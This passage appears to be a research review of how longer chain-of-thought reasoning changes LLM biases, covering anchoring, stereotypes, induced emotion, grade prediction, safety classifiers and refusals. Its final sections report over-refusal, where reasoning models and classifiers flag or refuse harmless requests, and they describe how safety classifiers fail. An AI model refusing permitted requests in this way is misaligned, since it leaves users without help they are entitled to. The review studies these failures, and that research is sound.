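| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

Claude stayed within the limits and used far fewer tokens than the larger ones allowed. GPT-5.1's reasoning hardly lengthened as the limit rose above zero, because the service converted each positive limit to an effort level. Thinking cannot be turned off in DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3, and the limits did not constrain them. At the 1,024-token limit, 79% of DeepSeek-R1's calls and 52% of Qwen3's went over.

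Kraishan therefore based the analysis on the number of tokens each model actually wrote, and no model became reliably less biased as it wrote more. Claude is the cleanest test because its reasoning ranged from nothing to several hundred tokens, and the size of its bias barely changed. GPT-5.1's bias grew (p = .018), but it had only two real levels of reasoning, so this result only compares no thinking with about 117 tokens of it.

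The highest average for any scenario was about 3,400 tokens. Current models can write tens of thousands, so these results don't show whether a bias grows in very long reasoning.

### Anchoring and the reversed biases

Averaging over six biases can hide opposite effects, so Kraishan also scored each bias separately. The p-values in the table are corrected for the number of tests.

| Bias | Human tendency | Average score | p |
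|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Estimates move toward a number just seen | +0.163 | .037 |
| Framing | Choices depend on whether the wording stresses gains or losses | −0.336 | .010 |
| Escalation of commitment | Past investment encourages more investment | −0.070 | .197 |
| Confirmation | People favor evidence for what they already believe | −0.139 | .227 |
| Loss aversion | Losses count for more than equal gains | −0.586 | .256 |
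| Availability | Events that come to mind easily seem more likely | −0.035 | .256 |

Anchoring was positive in all seven models, ranging from 0.11 to 0.20. The average of 0.163 is a shift of about 16 percentage points on a scale from 0% to 100%. Longer reasoning did not reliably change this influence. If the number in the question is irrelevant to the right budget, any influence it has is overweighting. That standard may be slightly too strict, because a model could reasonably take the number as a hint from the person asking.

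The framing effect ran opposite to the human direction, which is surprising given that Malberg and colleagues found average scores of +0.41 for framing and +0.39 for anchoring in 20 earlier models. Kraishan suggests that training on human preferences may have pushed newer models past neutral and into the opposite bias. A model that simply chose the highest average payoff would also score negative on loss aversion, so a negative score there isn't necessarily a mistake.

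The scoring may also explain why Kraishan found a negative framing effect in every model. For most tests, Malberg and colleagues subtract the treatment answer from the control answer and multiply the result by k. Kraishan's formula reverses the subtraction, but Kraishan reports applying k as the benchmark specifies. Without an adjustment for the reversal, an ordinary human-like framing effect would come out negative. Anchoring may be an exception, because the benchmark also has a more general formula that measures how far each answer lies from a reference value.

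This possible error would not affect the results on the size of each bias, but it could reverse how to interpret another finding. As Claude and GPT-5.1 wrote more, their signed scores became more negative, which Kraishan interprets as a drift away from human biases. If the signs are wrong, the models may have drifted toward human biases instead. Either way, the change is small, about 0.05 for Claude between no reasoning and 620 tokens.

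Five scenarios per bias is also a small sample. The loss aversion results pointed the same way for all seven models, and by a wide margin, but they varied so much between scenarios that they could be due to chance. Even if all five scenarios point in the same direction, a test that counts only directions gives p = .063, just above the usual threshold of .05. The experiment is good evidence that anchoring persists after a few hundred or a few thousand tokens of reasoning, but it can't rule out a moderate rise or fall in any one bias.

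### Restating the anchor

Kraishan also told the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell slightly on all five scenarios, by 0.015 on average (p = .057), or about a tenth of its original size. It fell in five of the seven models. Restating the numbers makes the anchor more prominent, so anchoring should have increased if prominence alone determined the anchor's influence.

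If the effect is real, a consideration can take up more of the text and still have less influence on the verdict. Writing out the anchor number may help a model treat it as a detail of the question rather than a starting point for the answer. The instruction gave no argument against the anchor, so it differs from the human experiments on considering the opposite.

Kraishan contrasts this result with longer reasoning, which did not lower anchoring. But neither effect is statistically significant, and the analysis of reasoning length could easily have missed a change as small as 0.015. Kraishan also didn't test an instruction to restate something else, so any extra step before the answer might have had a similar effect.

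### Stereotyped associations

In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) found a much larger effect of reasoning. They started from the grammar task of Liu and colleagues. People seem to learn both artificial grammars and stereotypes from repeated exposure, without deliberate thought. If a chain of thought disrupts knowledge learned this way, it should make a model worse at the grammar task but less prone to stereotypes.

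In Apsel and Jones's test, a model reads a shuffled list of words about careers and families and assigns each word one of two names, such as Ben or Julia. The bias score is the share of career words given to Ben, plus the share of family words given to Julia, minus 1. A model that always follows the stereotype scores 1, and one that splits the names evenly scores 0. They ran 15 such tests 50 times each, covering race, gender, religion and health.

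| Model family | Standard | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The average scores for GPT and Claude fell by about 69%. Apsel and Jones also report a best-case reduction of 91%. The Claude result is more convincing because it compares Claude Opus 4.1 with thinking on and off, whereas the GPT result compares two different models, GPT-4.1 and o3. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also tested with thinking on and off, and its scores hardly changed.

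A second experiment tested whether reasoning weakens associations in general. The word "cause" often appears near bad things and "restore" near good ones, although people rate both words as neutral. The models reproduced these associations, and reasoning did not significantly change them in any model family. This counts against the idea that reasoning simply disrupts statistical associations. Apsel and Jones suggest that developers train models to avoid social stereotypes and that reasoning gives this training more chance to affect the answer. Models get no such training for words like "cause", so under this explanation reasoning would not weaken those associations.

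The differences between stereotypes fit this explanation. Reasoning had the largest effect on associations between race and guilt, which are widely recognized as harmful, and almost no effect on associations with skin tone, where words like "dark" and "light" have many other meanings. A model may therefore need to recognize a stereotype before its reasoning can correct for it, or it may just recognize the test. Apsel and Jones acknowledge that a model with a low score could still show bias in other ways, and they cite earlier work in which reasoning increased social bias on some more explicit measures.

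### Induced disgust, anger and fear

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) reports that reasoning can make a model both more rational and easier to sway. The study mostly used small open models, including Qwen3, which can run with thinking on or off. When models without thinking chose between a sure sum and a gamble, their choices often barely depended on the average payoff. With thinking on, Qwen3 switched sharply to the gamble once it was worth more than the sure sum.

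Tak and colleagues then induced emotions unrelated to the task, either by prompting the model to pretend to feel an emotion or by adding a pattern associated with that emotion to its internal activations. They call the second method steering.

In the disgust test, models rated short moral scenarios, such as one about a man who cooks and eats his dog after a car kills it. They rated how wrong each act was and how much punishment it deserved, which together made up a condemnation score, and separately rated its harm. Disgust raised condemnation, but condemnation still rose with perceived harm, particularly in thinking models. In the equation for a judge's score, this looks like a rise in b, the general harshness, more than a change in the weight on harm. However, the evidence that the weight changed little is weak, because a correlation can stay the same when a weight changes. Psychologists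 also dispute whether disgust makes people's moral judgments harsher.

The results for anger show a clearer difference between thinking and non-thinking models. The models read about wrongdoing, such as a used-car salesman hiding a defect, then rated how strongly they agreed that the person deserved blame and severe punishment. When Tak and colleagues steered the models toward anger, thinking models tended to give harsher ratings. With thinking off, the increase was smaller, absent or reversed in some models. The facts of each case were the same, so reasoning seems to have amplified an irrelevant influence. However, that influence came from inside the model, not from a salient detail in the text.

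When the emotion comes from a prompt, it is harder to call the model's choice an error. In one example, a Qwen3 model told to pretend to be afraid had to choose between saving one life for certain and an option that would save at least three. In its chain of thought, the model correctly calculated that the second option would save 3.5 lives on average, but it chose the first because the prompt had asked for fear. That is a terrible moral judgment but a reasonable way to follow the instruction. A model that thinks for longer may simply be better at acting as the prompt asks.

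Another test by Tak and colleagues is nearly the right design for studying a judge. An authority figure accuses a student or employee of wrongdoing, and the case includes two facts in favor of each side. A further sentence adds a prejudicial cue, for example that the student is on academic probation. Neither anger nor sadness reliably changed how far the models followed the cue. But they compared emotional states with each other and did not report whether the cue had more influence with thinking on.

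### Why the answers differ by bias

These differences may arise because reasoning helps when it gives the model something better to rely on than the salient feature. For a gamble, it provides a calculation. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models (2022)* found an early example with the cognitive reflection test, a set of short puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. Step-by-step reasoning helped ChatGPT models avoid those answers, although they could solve most of the puzzles without it. For stereotypes, the model seems to rely instead on a norm learned in training, which would explain why Claude improved on race and gender but not on "cause" and "restore".

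The budget scenario offers no such replacement because nothing in it determines how much to spend on promotion. A longer chain of thought can add arguments for a high or low share but can't calculate the right one, and 87% may be the only number available. In the vehicle task, models did find a rule to rely on when they reasoned, but it worked less well than looking up the answer. When an emotion has been induced, the model can treat that distorting emotion as a premise and reason from it.

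Newer results are also mixed. In *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, extended thinking helped on questions about what a speaker really meant, where the literal reading was misleading. It hurt on some questions about everyday physics, where the model sometimes abandoned a correct first answer after thinking further. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested reasoning about other people's beliefs and intentions and found that longer chains of thought were correlated with more failures. Harder questions alone could explain that correlation, but limiting the reasoning also reduced the failures.

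In the same experiments, models often took a shortcut that resembles focalism. They started from the multiple-choice options and looked for ways to justify one of them, instead of working out the answer from the story. Making them reason before consulting the options reduced the influence of wrong options, so the order of the reasoning mattered as well as its length.

By this account, an LLM judge should benefit most from reasoning when its instructions specify how to combine the considerations in a case. A judge that rates harm on a loosely worded scale is in much the same position as the marketing manager.

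## Predicting from several cues as reasoning lengthens

A model that predicts a number from several facts about a person must weight each fact, and researchers can compare its prediction with the real number. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) used such a task in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* to test whether longer reasoning changes what a model relies on. The title refers to cases where a model does worse when it uses more computing power to answer. This task shows how several considerations gain or lose influence together, whereas Kraishan measured the influence of one irrelevant feature at a time.

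### Predicting grades from a student's day

Gema and colleagues used records of 500 students from a public dataset. Each record lists the student's stress level, gender, and daily hours of study, sleep, exercise, social life and extracurricular activities. The model predicts the student's grade on a scale from 0 to 10. One version of the prompt gives no examples, so the model must rely on its general knowledge. Two others include 8 or 16 other students with their grades. The task closely resembles the grade predictions in the human dilution experiments.

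In the dataset, study hours correlate with actual grades at 0.73 and sleep correlates at −0.10, so a good predictor should rely mainly on study hours and largely ignore sleep.

Gema and colleagues varied the length of reasoning in two main ways. In the controlled version, the prompt stated a token budget, told the model to use all of it, and included keywords such as "think harder" and "ultrathink". For the zero budget, they turned thinking off, except in OpenAI's o-series models, which always reason. They ran those models at low, medium and high effort. In the natural version, the prompt mentioned no budget, and they ranked five answers to each question from the shortest reasoning to the longest. They also recorded how much each model wrote, which rose with the requested budget in all nine models.

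### From study time to sleep

Gema and colleagues correlated the models' predictions with each feature across the students to see which ones the models relied on. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4 in the controlled version.

| Correlation with | Actual grades | Predictions, thinking off | Predictions, smallest budget | Predictions, largest budget | Largest budget, 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
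| Study hours | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.84 |
| Sleep | −0.10 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| Exercise | −0.36 | −0.38 | −0.56 | −0.52 | −0.45 |
| Stress | 0.58 | 0.08 | −0.12 | −0.16 | 0.66 |

As Claude reasoned longer, its predictions depended less on study and more on sleep. It also began to predict lower grades for stressed students, although stressed students in this dataset had higher grades, presumably because they studied more. The correlation between its predictions and the actual grades fell from 0.30 to 0.14.

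Claude already did badly with thinking off. Ranking the students by study hours alone would have given a correlation of 0.73. Most of the change came from turning thinking on at all, although Gema and colleagues describe the problem as getting progressively worse. The smallest thinking budget accounted for about 85% of the rise for sleep and 60% of the fall for study hours.

One student, for example, studied for 6.2 hours a day, slept for 6.4 and exercised for 9, and his grade was 7.3. Claude predicted 7.2 with thinking off, 6.7 with a budget of 1,024 tokens and 5 with a budget of 16,384. In both chains of thought, Claude acknowledged that he studied a lot, then dwelt on the nine hours of exercise and the short sleep. In the longer one, it called the exercise "the primary barrier to academic success".

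### Correlations and weights

These correlations are not weights, because the features are related to each other. The hours in that student's record add up to exactly 24, so more exercise has to mean less of something else. Stress and study probably rise together. Suppose they have a correlation of 0.8, and a model predicts grades from study hours alone. Its predictions then have a correlation of 1 with study hours. If it starts to subtract an equal amount for stress, with both features measured in standard deviations, the correlation becomes

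(1 − 0.8) / √(1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8) = 0.2 / 0.63 = 0.32

The weight on study hours hasn't changed. Some of the fall from 0.43 to 0.22 in Claude's predictions could likewise come from a growing penalty for stress.

Even so, the correlations show that the relative weights changed, since the correlation with study hours shrank while the one with sleep nearly doubled. General harshness or a uniform increase in every feature's effect would have left the correlations unchanged, and extra random error would have moved them all toward zero. A regression of the predictions on all the features at once would show which weights changed and by how much.

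### Which models made larger errors

Gema and colleagues counted a change in a model's average error as a trend only if it exceeded 0.05 grade points and the confidence intervals did not overlap. Average errors for the Claude and OpenAI models were roughly between half a point and one point. The table shows how average error changed as reasoning lengthened when the prompt contained no examples.

| Model | Controlled | Natural |
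|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Larger errors | Larger errors |
| o3-mini | Larger errors | Larger errors |
| Claude Opus 4 | Larger errors | No clear trend |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Larger errors | No clear trend |
| Claude Sonnet 4, o3, o4-mini, QwQ-32B | No clear trend | No clear trend |
| Qwen3-32B | Smaller errors | No clear trend |

Longer reasoning made predictions clearly worse in four of the nine models when the prompt required it, and in two when the length varied by itself. Gema and colleagues report that the other models also gave too much weight to sleep and stress, but the steady decline with length was clearest in the Claude models. o3's predictions already matched the grades very poorly at the lowest effort, and the match then followed a U shape as effort increased.

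The DeepSeek result is less reliable than it looks. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes answered with the student's ID number instead of a grade, and Gema and colleagues capped these errors at 1,000 points. With 500 students and three repetitions, a single such answer could add up to two-thirds of a point to the average error, so a few of them could look like a trend.

### What worked examples changed

With 16 examples in the prompt, Claude Opus 4's predictions correlated at 0.84 to 0.88 with study hours and almost not at all with sleep, whatever the reasoning budget. They correlated with actual grades at 0.62 to 0.64. All nine models made smaller errors with examples, and only o3-mini still got worse with longer reasoning.

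The models often looked for the most similar student among the examples. In one case, Claude had to predict the grade of a woman who studied for 9.5 hours a day, slept little and was highly stressed. It found another woman with nearly the same routine and a grade of 8.98, and predicted 8.9. The first woman's true grade was also 8.98. The longer reasoning helped here, since Claude had predicted 8.7 with thinking off.

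Gema and colleagues then tested whether longer reasoning could compensate for misleading examples. They built a version of the data in which students who studied more got better grades overall, but worse grades within each subgroup. The average error was 0.2 to 0.25 when the examples came from the same subgroup as the test student, 0.5 to 0.65 when they came from all subgroups, and 1.2 to 1.5 when they came from a different subgroup. These errors stayed flat between 100 and 20,000 reasoning tokens. Examples seem to keep the weight given to each cue stable, whether they are right or wrong, so graded examples might stabilize an LLM judge too, provided they resemble the cases it will judge.

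### Counting with irrelevant details

Gema and colleagues used a simpler set of tasks to test whether models could ignore irrelevant details. In one question, the user has an apple and an orange, and a friend says there is a 61% probability that they are a Red Delicious and a navel orange. The model has to calculate how many fruits the user has, and the answer is always two. They wrote 2,500 questions with one to five numerical distractors like this one, and another 2,500 with snippets of Python code instead.

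Claude Opus 4 answered almost all the numerical questions correctly with little or no reasoning, but only 85–90% after long reasoning. With code snippets, its accuracy fell to about 80%. The Claude models also lost more accuracy with more distractors. This fits the definition of amplification well, because details that barely affected the answer after short reasoning affected it more after long reasoning.

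Claude's chain of thought for a similar question shows what went wrong. The user has a board game and a video game, there is a 13% probability that they are imported, and a friend thinks the total is probably even and unlikely to exceed 38. More than once, Claude reached the answer of two, but each time it went back to the percentages because it suspected that such precise numbers had a deeper meaning. It then multiplied 13 by 2 and answered 26. In its explanation, it took the word "calculate" as a sign that it should use the numbers.

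OpenAI's o-series models stayed above 92% accuracy throughout, despite the numerical distractors. They did less well with code, where o3 improved with longer reasoning in the controlled version but still scored lower than Claude Opus 4 did after its decline.

The models also had trouble with familiar-looking questions. In one, a room of n people has a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, and the model must say how many rooms there are. The question resembles the birthday paradox, but the answer is one. o3 did poorly on questions like this, and in the controlled version it did better when extra distractors made the paradox harder to recognize. Gema and colleagues infer that o3 was applying a memorized solution. They could not read its reasoning to confirm this, though Claude and DeepSeek-R1 often began by naming the paradox. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*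 (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites related evidence that the length of a model's reasoning often reflects how close a problem is to its training data rather than how complex the problem is.

### Amplification, dilution or a search for complexity

The move toward weak cues could have several causes, each of which would change the weights differently. If reasoning amplifies whatever stands out, an unusual value such as nine hours of exercise should affect a prediction more than its size warrants, and the feature that gains influence should vary from student to student. If the cause is dilution, weight should spread over all the features, including gender and social life, and the predictions should move closer together. If the model is searching for complexity, it should give weight to details it can use in a calculation or an explanation, and little to equally prominent details that it can't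 use this way.

The results on the counting tasks best fit the idea that models look for complexity. Gema and colleagues also tried distractors about philosophy, cognitive biases and AI alignment, and accuracy fell by at most two percentage points. One of these distractors suggested a wrong total of four. If prominence alone were enough to mislead the models, that should have done at least as much harm as a remark about Red Delicious apples. Longer reasoning also did no harm on a set of school arithmetic problems with irrelevant details, where the real question already gave the models something to calculate. But the models wrote fewer than 1,000 reasoning tokens on these problems, so they had less opportunity to get distracted.

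*Lost in the Noise* (2026), a later study of distractors, supports the same conclusion. It reports that models reasoned for longer and answered less accurately when distractors were more similar to the question, but that longer distractors did not lengthen the output. The models apparently mistook similar material for useful information.

The grades are harder to explain, because even dilution would not account for sleep ending up with more than twice the correlation of study hours. The student who exercised for nine hours a day looks like a case of amplification, but he is a single example. Across all the students, the features that gained influence were sleep, exercise and stress, which fit the familiar explanation that tired, stressed students do badly. Longer reasoning gives a model room to generate that explanation. Something similar may have happened to the jam tasters who analyzed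 their reasons.

The story may also be true of students in general. Without examples, a model has no evidence that in this dataset sleep hardly matters and stress goes with good grades. Its weights were wrong for these 500 students, but they may have been reasonable given the information it had. The experiment also did not vary how salient any feature was, because every record listed the same features in the same format. It shows that reasoning can make a model's weights worse, but not that salience determined which weights increased.

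### Objections and later results

A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where Gema and colleagues posted a summary of *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, suggested that confusion could cause both the long reasoning and the errors. A model that gets stuck on one attempt will write more and is also more likely to be wrong. Ranking five answers to the same question controls for the question's difficulty, but not for confusion on individual attempts.

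The objection is strong for the natural version. On 200 logic puzzles, all nine models were less accurate in their longer natural attempts, but when Gema and colleagues requested more reasoning, four models became more accurate and none clearly declined. The largest loss in the counting tasks, DeepSeek-R1's fall from 70% to 30% with five distractors, also appeared only in the natural version. The objection is weaker for the Claude results, because each point in the controlled version averages all the answers given under one budget, regardless of their length.

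The controlled version has a different weakness, which is that telling a model it must use thousands of tokens on a trivial question may imply that the question is hard. Gema and colleagues therefore ran a third version that told models they need not use the whole budget. The Claude models still got worse with longer reasoning, but the decline on the grades task was smaller for Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, so the instruction may have caused part of the original effect.

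Other researchers have found losses on different tasks, though mostly without controlling length. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) compares answers with and without a chain of thought on the same medical texts. All four models examined lost more from reasoning on the items where they wrote more. Zhou, Ling and colleagues, in *When More Thinking Hurts*, found that extended reasoning was associated with abandoning correct answers, as Claude did with the two games. The same objection about confusion applies to both results.

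All nine models in the grades experiment date from the first half of 2025, and irrelevant text does not always make newer models reason for longer. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), a few hundred tokens of distracting text shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18% on average, and longer prompts cut it by half. Accuracy fell mostly on medium and hard problems. Such a model may make mistakes because it reasons too little about the real question rather than because it dwells on a distractor.

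*OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that thinking does not generally harm answers to easy questions. It compared the same models with and without thinking on 133 easy math problems and 1,327 simple questions from 72 fields.

| Model | Accuracy, thinking off | Accuracy, thinking on | Average thinking tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 89.0% | 93.8% | 1,519 |
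| Qwen3-8B | 95.9% | 98.1% | 1,588 |
| Qwen3-235B | 96.9% | 98.3% | 1,632 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.4% | 99.3% | 706 |

Thinking wasted tokens, but every model in the table became slightly more accurate, including Claude Sonnet 4, even though longer reasoning made it worse at counting fruit. The difference is probably due to the questions. Aggarwal and colleagues removed ambiguous general questions by keeping only those for which another model gave the expected answer eight times out of eight. A typical question asks for the length of a one-meter steel rod in centimeters. It contains no misleading details or competing considerations, whereas an LLM judge assessing an essay or a piece of medical advice usually faces plenty of both.

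## Safety classifiers that reason their way to false alarms

A safety classifier that thinks for long enough about a harmless request can usually find some way the request could cause harm. If reasoning makes judges overweight salient risks, turning thinking on should produce more false alarms. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) found striking examples of this, and also found that thinking made classifiers worse at catching harmful text when very few false alarms were acceptable. But in the paper's error counts, two models became more lenient on safety with thinking on, and studies of refusals and content moderation have also found effects in both directions.

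### Two tasks, with thinking on and off

Chegini and colleagues gave models two tasks. In safety classification, the model decides whether a user's prompt or a chatbot's response is safe. These texts came from eight public datasets, including ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot. In hallucination detection, the model reads a question, a reference passage and an answer, and decides whether the passage supports the answer. A false positive is a safe text that the model flags as unsafe, or a supported answer that it flags as unsupported.

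They tested 11 models: five ordinary chat models from the Llama and Qwen families, three reasoning models, and three models with extra training for one of the tasks. To turn thinking on in a chat model, they asked it to give its reasoning before its verdict. To turn thinking off in a reasoning model, they started its reply with an empty thinking section.

To get a score as well as a verdict, they wrote the start of the verdict themselves and recorded the probabilities the model gave to "Safe" and "Unsafe" as the next word. With thinking on, they did this after the model finished reasoning. By default, a classifier flags a text when the probability of "unsafe" passes 50%, but an operator who wants fewer false alarms can raise that threshold.

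### Recall when false alarms are limited

Recall, or hit rate, is the share of harmful texts that a classifier catches. Suppose a classifier scores 1,000 harmless and 100 harmful texts, and the operator accepts a false positive rate of 1%, or 10 false alarms. The operator raises the threshold until only 10 harmless texts score above it. If that threshold is 90% with thinking off, and 40 harmful texts score above it, recall is 40%. Now suppose that with thinking on, more of the harmless texts score close to 100%. The threshold has to rise to 99.8%, only 14 harmful texts score above it, and recall falls to 14%.

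The same classifier may still be more accurate with thinking on at the default threshold. If it catches 70 harmful texts with 130 false alarms when thinking is off, and 77 with 100 false alarms when thinking is on, its accuracy rises from 85.5% to 88.8%.

Chegini and colleagues found this combination in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model they had trained for safety classification. Thinking raised its average accuracy from 76.9% to 80.6%, but its recall at a 1% false positive rate fell from 40.0% to 13.8%. The table shows this model and several others. The DeepSeek-R1 in the table is a smaller Qwen model trained on reasoning from the original DeepSeek-R1.

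| Model and task | Accuracy, off | Accuracy, on | Recall at 1%, off | Recall at 1%, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-trained Llama 8B, safety | 76.9% | 80.6% | 40.0% | 13.8% |
| Ordinary Llama 8B, safety | 80.0% | 77.7% | 31.8% | 29.5% |
| QwQ-32B, safety | 80.4% | 80.6% | 31.7% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B), safety | 81.9% | 80.2% | 39.9% | 22.3% |
| QwQ-32B, hallucination | 81.4% | 85.8% | 51.8% | 39.2% |

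With thinking on, every model had lower average recall at the 1% false positive limit on both tasks. Thinking improved accuracy less consistently, and two of the nine models tested on safety became less accurate. The loss of recall shrinks under a looser limit. At a 5% false positive rate, the safety-trained Llama caught 62.6% of harmful texts with thinking off and 46.0% with thinking on. The right limit depends on how serious each kind of error is.

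### From 9% to 99%

Chegini and colleagues tracked how scores changed during reasoning by interrupting the model after every token, making it answer immediately and recording the probability of "unsafe". One prompt from ToxicChat asked for a script for a one-minute YouTube video about making money with AI tools. The dataset labels it safe, and the ordinary Llama 8B model's probability of "unsafe" started at 9%.

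The probability fell to about 0% while the model described the video as creative and possibly educational. It then jumped to 65% around the words "However, it", before the model had named any danger. It dropped to about 10% when the model returned to the topic of making money, climbed above 90% as the model discussed people who might fall for scams, and finished at 99%. The chain of thought was under 100 tokens.

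In a second example, the model called the message "Hey, I have a query" too vague to assess, speculated that it might lead to a harmful request, and also ended at 99%.

Neither prompt mentions any danger. The model introduced the risk and then treated it as decisive. People similarly come to think an event is more likely after explaining how it could happen. We can't tell from these readings whether the model overestimated the chance of a scam or gave a small chance too much weight. The jump at "However" also suggests that the probability partly reflects where the argument seems to be heading.

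### Selection and polarized scores

Chegini and colleagues then averaged these trajectories over the texts that a model had wrongly flagged. The average rose steadily toward certainty on both tasks and in all the models they plotted, and they concluded that reasoning systematically inflates confidence in errors. But the average includes only texts that the model ended up flagging, so every trajectory has to finish above 50%.

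Suppose a classifier initially gives each of 1,000 harmless texts a 9% probability of being unsafe, and reasoning moves 90 of them to 99% and the other 910 to 0.1%. The average over all 1,000 is still 9%, so reasoning has not favored "unsafe" overall. But the average over the 90 false positives rises from 9% to 99%. The average over the other 910 falls from 9% to 0.1%, and someone could use that fall to argue that reasoning inflates confidence that texts are safe.

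Selection doesn't explain why the errors end near 99% instead of, say, 60%. The distribution of all the scores is better evidence on that point. With thinking off, the safety-trained Llama gave many texts a probability between 30% and 70%. With thinking on, it scored most texts below 10% or above 90%. This shift toward both extremes resembles a rise in k, the term that scales every consideration equally.

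A rise in k can't be the whole explanation, though. Recall at a fixed false positive rate depends only on how the texts rank, so if reasoning had merely stretched the scores, recall would still be 40%, unless many scores had become so extreme that they tied. Some harmless texts must have started to outscore harmful ones. The chance that a random harmful text outscored a random harmless one fell from 88.4% to 85.5%. Accuracy rose anyway, probably because the default threshold of 50% suited the new scores better.

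Extra weight on an imagined risk could have changed the ranking this way, but so could larger random errors. Chegini and colleagues did not use counterfactual pairs, so their data can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

### Whether thinking favors "unsafe"

If reasoning generally pushed verdicts toward "unsafe", the overall false positive rate should be higher with thinking on. Chegini and colleagues report a rate of 15.3% for the safety-trained Llama with thinking on and interpret it as over-flagging, but they give no rate for thinking off. In the published version, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) give counts of how verdicts changed for two ordinary chat models at the default threshold. The table shows the rates calculated from those counts, along with the criterion c from signal detection theory. A lower c means a judge flags more readily.

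| Model and task | False positives, off | False positives, on | Recall, off | Recall, on | c, off | c, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, safety | 12.9% | 5.3% | 69.5% | 52.3% | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 14B, safety | 20.8% | 11.3% | 79.9% | 71.7% | −0.01 | 0.32 |
| Llama 8B, hallucination | 2.8% | 14.7% | 34.9% | 59.9% | 1.15 | 0.40 |
| Qwen 14B, hallucination | 20.9% | 16.2% | 78.4% | 76.5% | 0.01 | 0.13 |

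On safety, thinking roughly halved both models' false positives. It removed 705 of Llama 8B's 1,095 false positives and added only 63, although it did lead that model to flag the YouTube script. Thinking also made Llama 8B miss 998 harmful texts that it had caught with thinking off, so its accuracy fell. The main effect was to make the model more lenient, since its sensitivity (d′) hardly changed, from 1.64 with thinking off to 1.67 with thinking on.

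The YouTube script is therefore a real but unusual failure. The fall in false positives is also compatible with the fall in recall at the 1% false-positive limit. With thinking on, Llama 8B still raised 453 false alarms on 8,474 safe texts, and the limit allows only 84. If the model is nearly certain that most of those 453 texts are harmful, a threshold high enough to exclude them will also miss many texts that are harmful.

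Results differed for hallucination detection, where Llama 8B flagged five times as many faithful answers with thinking on but also caught far more unsupported ones. Checking an answer against a passage requires looking for discrepancies, and a model that thinks longer probably finds more of them, both real and imagined. But Qwen 14B became slightly more lenient with thinking on, so even on this task the direction of the effect depends on the model.

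### Combining both modes and other remedies

The most successful remedy was to average the scores from the two modes. A harmless text that scores 9% without thinking and 99% with it averages 54%, well below a harmful text that scores 95% both times. For QwQ-32B on hallucination detection, recall at the 1% limit was 58.0% with the average, 51.8% with thinking off and 39.2% with thinking on. The average also matched the accuracy of thinking on. Since it beat both modes on recall, they must make partly different mistakes.

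Averaging worked less well on safety. For the ordinary Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, it raised recall from 24.1% to 33.0%, but turning thinking off alone raised it to 36.1%.

Chegini and colleagues also told models to answer "unsafe" only if they were at least a given percentage certain. With thinking on, a 90% threshold raised QwQ-32B's recall on ToxicChat from 21.5% to 40.1%. Results were still better overall with thinking off.

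Chegini and colleagues tested another remedy, similar to the human experiments on considering the opposite. They had Llama 8B list reasons why a text might be unsafe and reasons why it might be safe before deciding. On one dataset, this raised recall at the 1% limit from 15.9% to about 21%, whichever list came first. With thinking off, recall was 44.0%. They concluded that one-sided reasoning was not the main problem. Although this was a single test of a small model, it is evidence against the simplest form of focalism, in which the judge errs because it never considers the other side.

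### Refusals in five model families

A chatbot that refuses a request has in effect classified it as harmful, so refusals offer another test. *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* (2026) compares 18 models, including five pairs of a reasoning model and a standard one from the same family. In each of three runs, every model received 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as questions about medical procedures or security research.

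| Reasoning model / standard model | Harmful refused, reasoning | Harmful refused, standard | Harmless refused, reasoning | Harmless refused, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 / V3 | 85% | 78% | 14% | 24% |
| QwQ 32B / Qwen 2.5 72B | 78% | 75% | 4% | 3% |
| o4-mini / GPT-4.1 Mini | 96% | 90% | 49% | 7% |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking / Instruct | 89% | 95% | 46% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash / 2.0 Flash | 91% | 97% | 39% | 32% |

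In four of the five families, the reasoning model refused more harmless requests than its partner, although QwQ's margin was only one percentage point. DeepSeek R1 refused fewer. Most of these pairs also differ in training, and QwQ and its partner differ in size. The best comparison is Qwen3, which the researchers describe as one base model with thinking on or off. Thinking made it refuse more harmless requests and fewer harmful ones. In signal detection terms, its sensitivity fell from 2.2 to 1.3 while its criterion barely moved, meaning that it became worse at telling the two kinds of request apart without becoming generally more cautious. This is almost the reverse of what happened to Llama 8B as a safety classifier.

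The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini sort 2,844 chains of thought into three types.

| Type of reasoning | Share | Harmful refused | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberative: treats the decision as difficult | 61% | 81% | 19% |
| Assessment: evaluates the request but treats the decision as obvious | 18% | 61% | 3% |
| Minimal: little or no reasoning about safety | 21% | 59% | 11% |

Models refused harmless requests about six times as often after deliberating as after a quick assessment. They also refused more of the harmful ones, so deliberation is associated with more refusals in general. The difference remained on 297 requests for which some models deliberated and others only made a quick assessment. That comparison controls for some requests being easier than others, but it doesn't control for the model, and a model that tends to refuse may also tend to deliberate.

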